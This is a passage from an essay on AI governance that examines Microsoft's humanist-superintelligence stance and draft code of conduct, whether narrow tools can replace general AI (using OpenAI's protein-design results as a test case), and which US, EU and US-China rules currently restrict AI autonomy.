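Microsoft has adopted some of the same language without waiting for a law. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says the company's AI division, which he leads, aims to build very capable systems that mostly specialise in one field and have limited autonomy. He argues that several such systems would be easier to control than one unlimited superintelligence. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability.

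Suleyman's main example is medicine. A Microsoft system called MAI-DxO solved 85 per cent of a set of very difficult diagnostic cases, while doctors, who had to work without colleagues or reference material, solved about 20 per cent. But MAI-DxO performs this narrow task by coordinating general-purpose language models, and it achieved its best score with OpenAI's o3. Another of Suleyman's examples, an AI companion that helps people learn and get things done, is hardly narrow even as a product.

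In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the models must accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down, and must stay within the tasks people have authorised. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* adds that they may not create their own goals. Microsoft also rejects a race to an all-purpose superintelligence that would undermine human control, even if that means giving up some capability, generality or autonomy.

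Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* mainly governs what models should do, whereas Aguirre's rules depend on what models are able to do. A general-purpose model could follow every rule in the code and keep all of its abilities. Microsoft has not trained any models on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027. The website that hosts the code also advertises a coding model as "agentic".

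Microsoft has already worked under a computing limit. Its agreement with OpenAI used to bar it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the size of the models it could train (Fortune, 2025). Suleyman called this "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. After the two companies revised the agreement, he announced a team to work on superintelligence. The cap had applied to Microsoft but not to its competitors, which helps explain why the company wanted it removed.

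Suleyman acknowledges that his own approach has the same problem. He writes that less safe forms of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that companies and governments will have to coordinate to prevent this. Until they do, Microsoft's restraint doesn't stop other developers from building general AI.

### Deciding what counts as narrow

A commenter on Byrnes's post described how a ban on general AI might fail. In this scenario, a company or government has improved its AI for years and profited from each upgrade. When somebody objects that the next upgrade would produce a general intelligence, the owner insists that the system is still narrow, especially if a competitor would gain from any delay. The commenter also cited an argument that governments are unlikely to restrict narrow AI, and that without a clear boundary between the two they cannot restrict general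 AI either.

Even if generality is a matter of degree, the law could still set a limit on it, since laws often draw somewhat arbitrary lines across continuous quantities, such as a driver's speed or blood alcohol. But regulators and developers would need to accept the same measurement. Computing power can be measured, but it is only loosely related to generality, so an enormous weather model might exceed the limit while a small chatbot stayed well below it. Generality is closer to what regulators care about, but no standard test for it exists, and developers would have a strong incentive to dispute the results.

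Some narrow tasks also need broad knowledge. Aguirre's example is driving. A fairly small system can drive reasonably well, but making it reliable enough for public roads requires it to understand a lot about the world, such as what a child is likely to do after a ball rolls into the street. A developer who improves a narrow product to make it safer may therefore make it more general.

### General models that design proteins

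Aguirre also argues that people would lose little by giving up AGI, because narrow tools could provide most of what they want. Physicists, for example, need better tools rather than an artificial physicist. If he is right, good narrow tools would weaken demand for general AI, and fewer developers would build it. In the example of ten developers, the total risk would fall to about 8 per cent if one built only safe narrow tools and this led five others to give up general AI.

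Protein design is a good test because specialised models for it have been among the greatest successes of narrow AI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could do much of the same work by reasoning and writing code. The table gives the results of OpenAI's computer tests comparing them with specialised models. The third row is for GPT-6.2, and the other rows are for an internal OpenAI model.

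| Task | General-purpose model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a given structural feature | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall shape | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein | About 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
| Predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence (score out of 1) | 0.38 | 0.93 (ESMFold2) |

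The first two rows come from Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) and the other two from IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. The specialised models do not all show the best a narrow system could do today. RFdiffusion, for instance, dates from 2023.

OpenAI and a partner, Onava, also made some of the proteins. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to them. A specialised model then proposed a sequence of amino acids for each shape, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make. Of the 322 that Onava tested, 35 attached to their targets. Infobae notes that RFdiffusion's developers had reported higher success rates, although these rates depend on how strictly researchers filter the candidates and what they count as attachment.

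UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* quotes Joy Jiao, OpenAI's head of life sciences research, as saying that key stages still need specialised models. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects these models to keep an advantage on most individual tasks, according to Markus Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets* (2026).

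But a narrow tool may not reduce demand for general AI, even if it is better at its task. Scientists can switch a general-purpose model from one protein task to another by changing the prompt, whereas a specialised model may need new software or more training. A laboratory that already pays for a general-purpose model may not want to maintain a dozen specialised ones for a modest gain in accuracy.

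Narrow tools can make general AI more attractive. In OpenAI's experiment, the specialised models made GPT-6.2 more useful by doing the steps it was worse at. If someone releases an excellent narrow tool in the hope of replacing general AI, agents may become its main users. Aguirre recommends something similar, combining a general model of roughly human ability with superhuman narrow tools under human supervision. This combination is both general and highly capable, so its safety would depend on keeping its autonomy low, but companies are under more commercial pressure to increase autonomy than any other property.

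The substitution argument is stronger where a law or safety requirement favours narrow tools. A hospital might choose a classifier over a better general-purpose model if only the classifier had passed a trial, or if the general-purpose model's developer faced much greater liability. Aguirre's liability rules are meant to create this kind of advantage. Without them, narrow tools have to compete on price and quality, and the protein results suggest competing will get harder.

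### What the law restricts now

No law in force in the United States or the European Union forbids companies from building AI that is general, autonomous and highly capable. Existing laws, such as the European data protection rule in the SCHUFA case, mostly limit autonomy in particular uses.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models. They must document their models and, if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, normally must also assess and reduce serious risks. Aguirre complains that the Act does not classify AGI as an unacceptable risk, does little to stop companies from developing it, and exempts military AI. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

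Bills in the US Congress have focused on testing models and controlling their release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a government testing programme before releasing them. Like Aguirre's plan, it uses a computing threshold, but to determine which models must be tested rather than to limit how much computing they can use.

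In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries thereby accepted a limit on AI autonomy, but it covers only that decision and includes no way to check compliance. It also doesn't restrict what AI either country can build.
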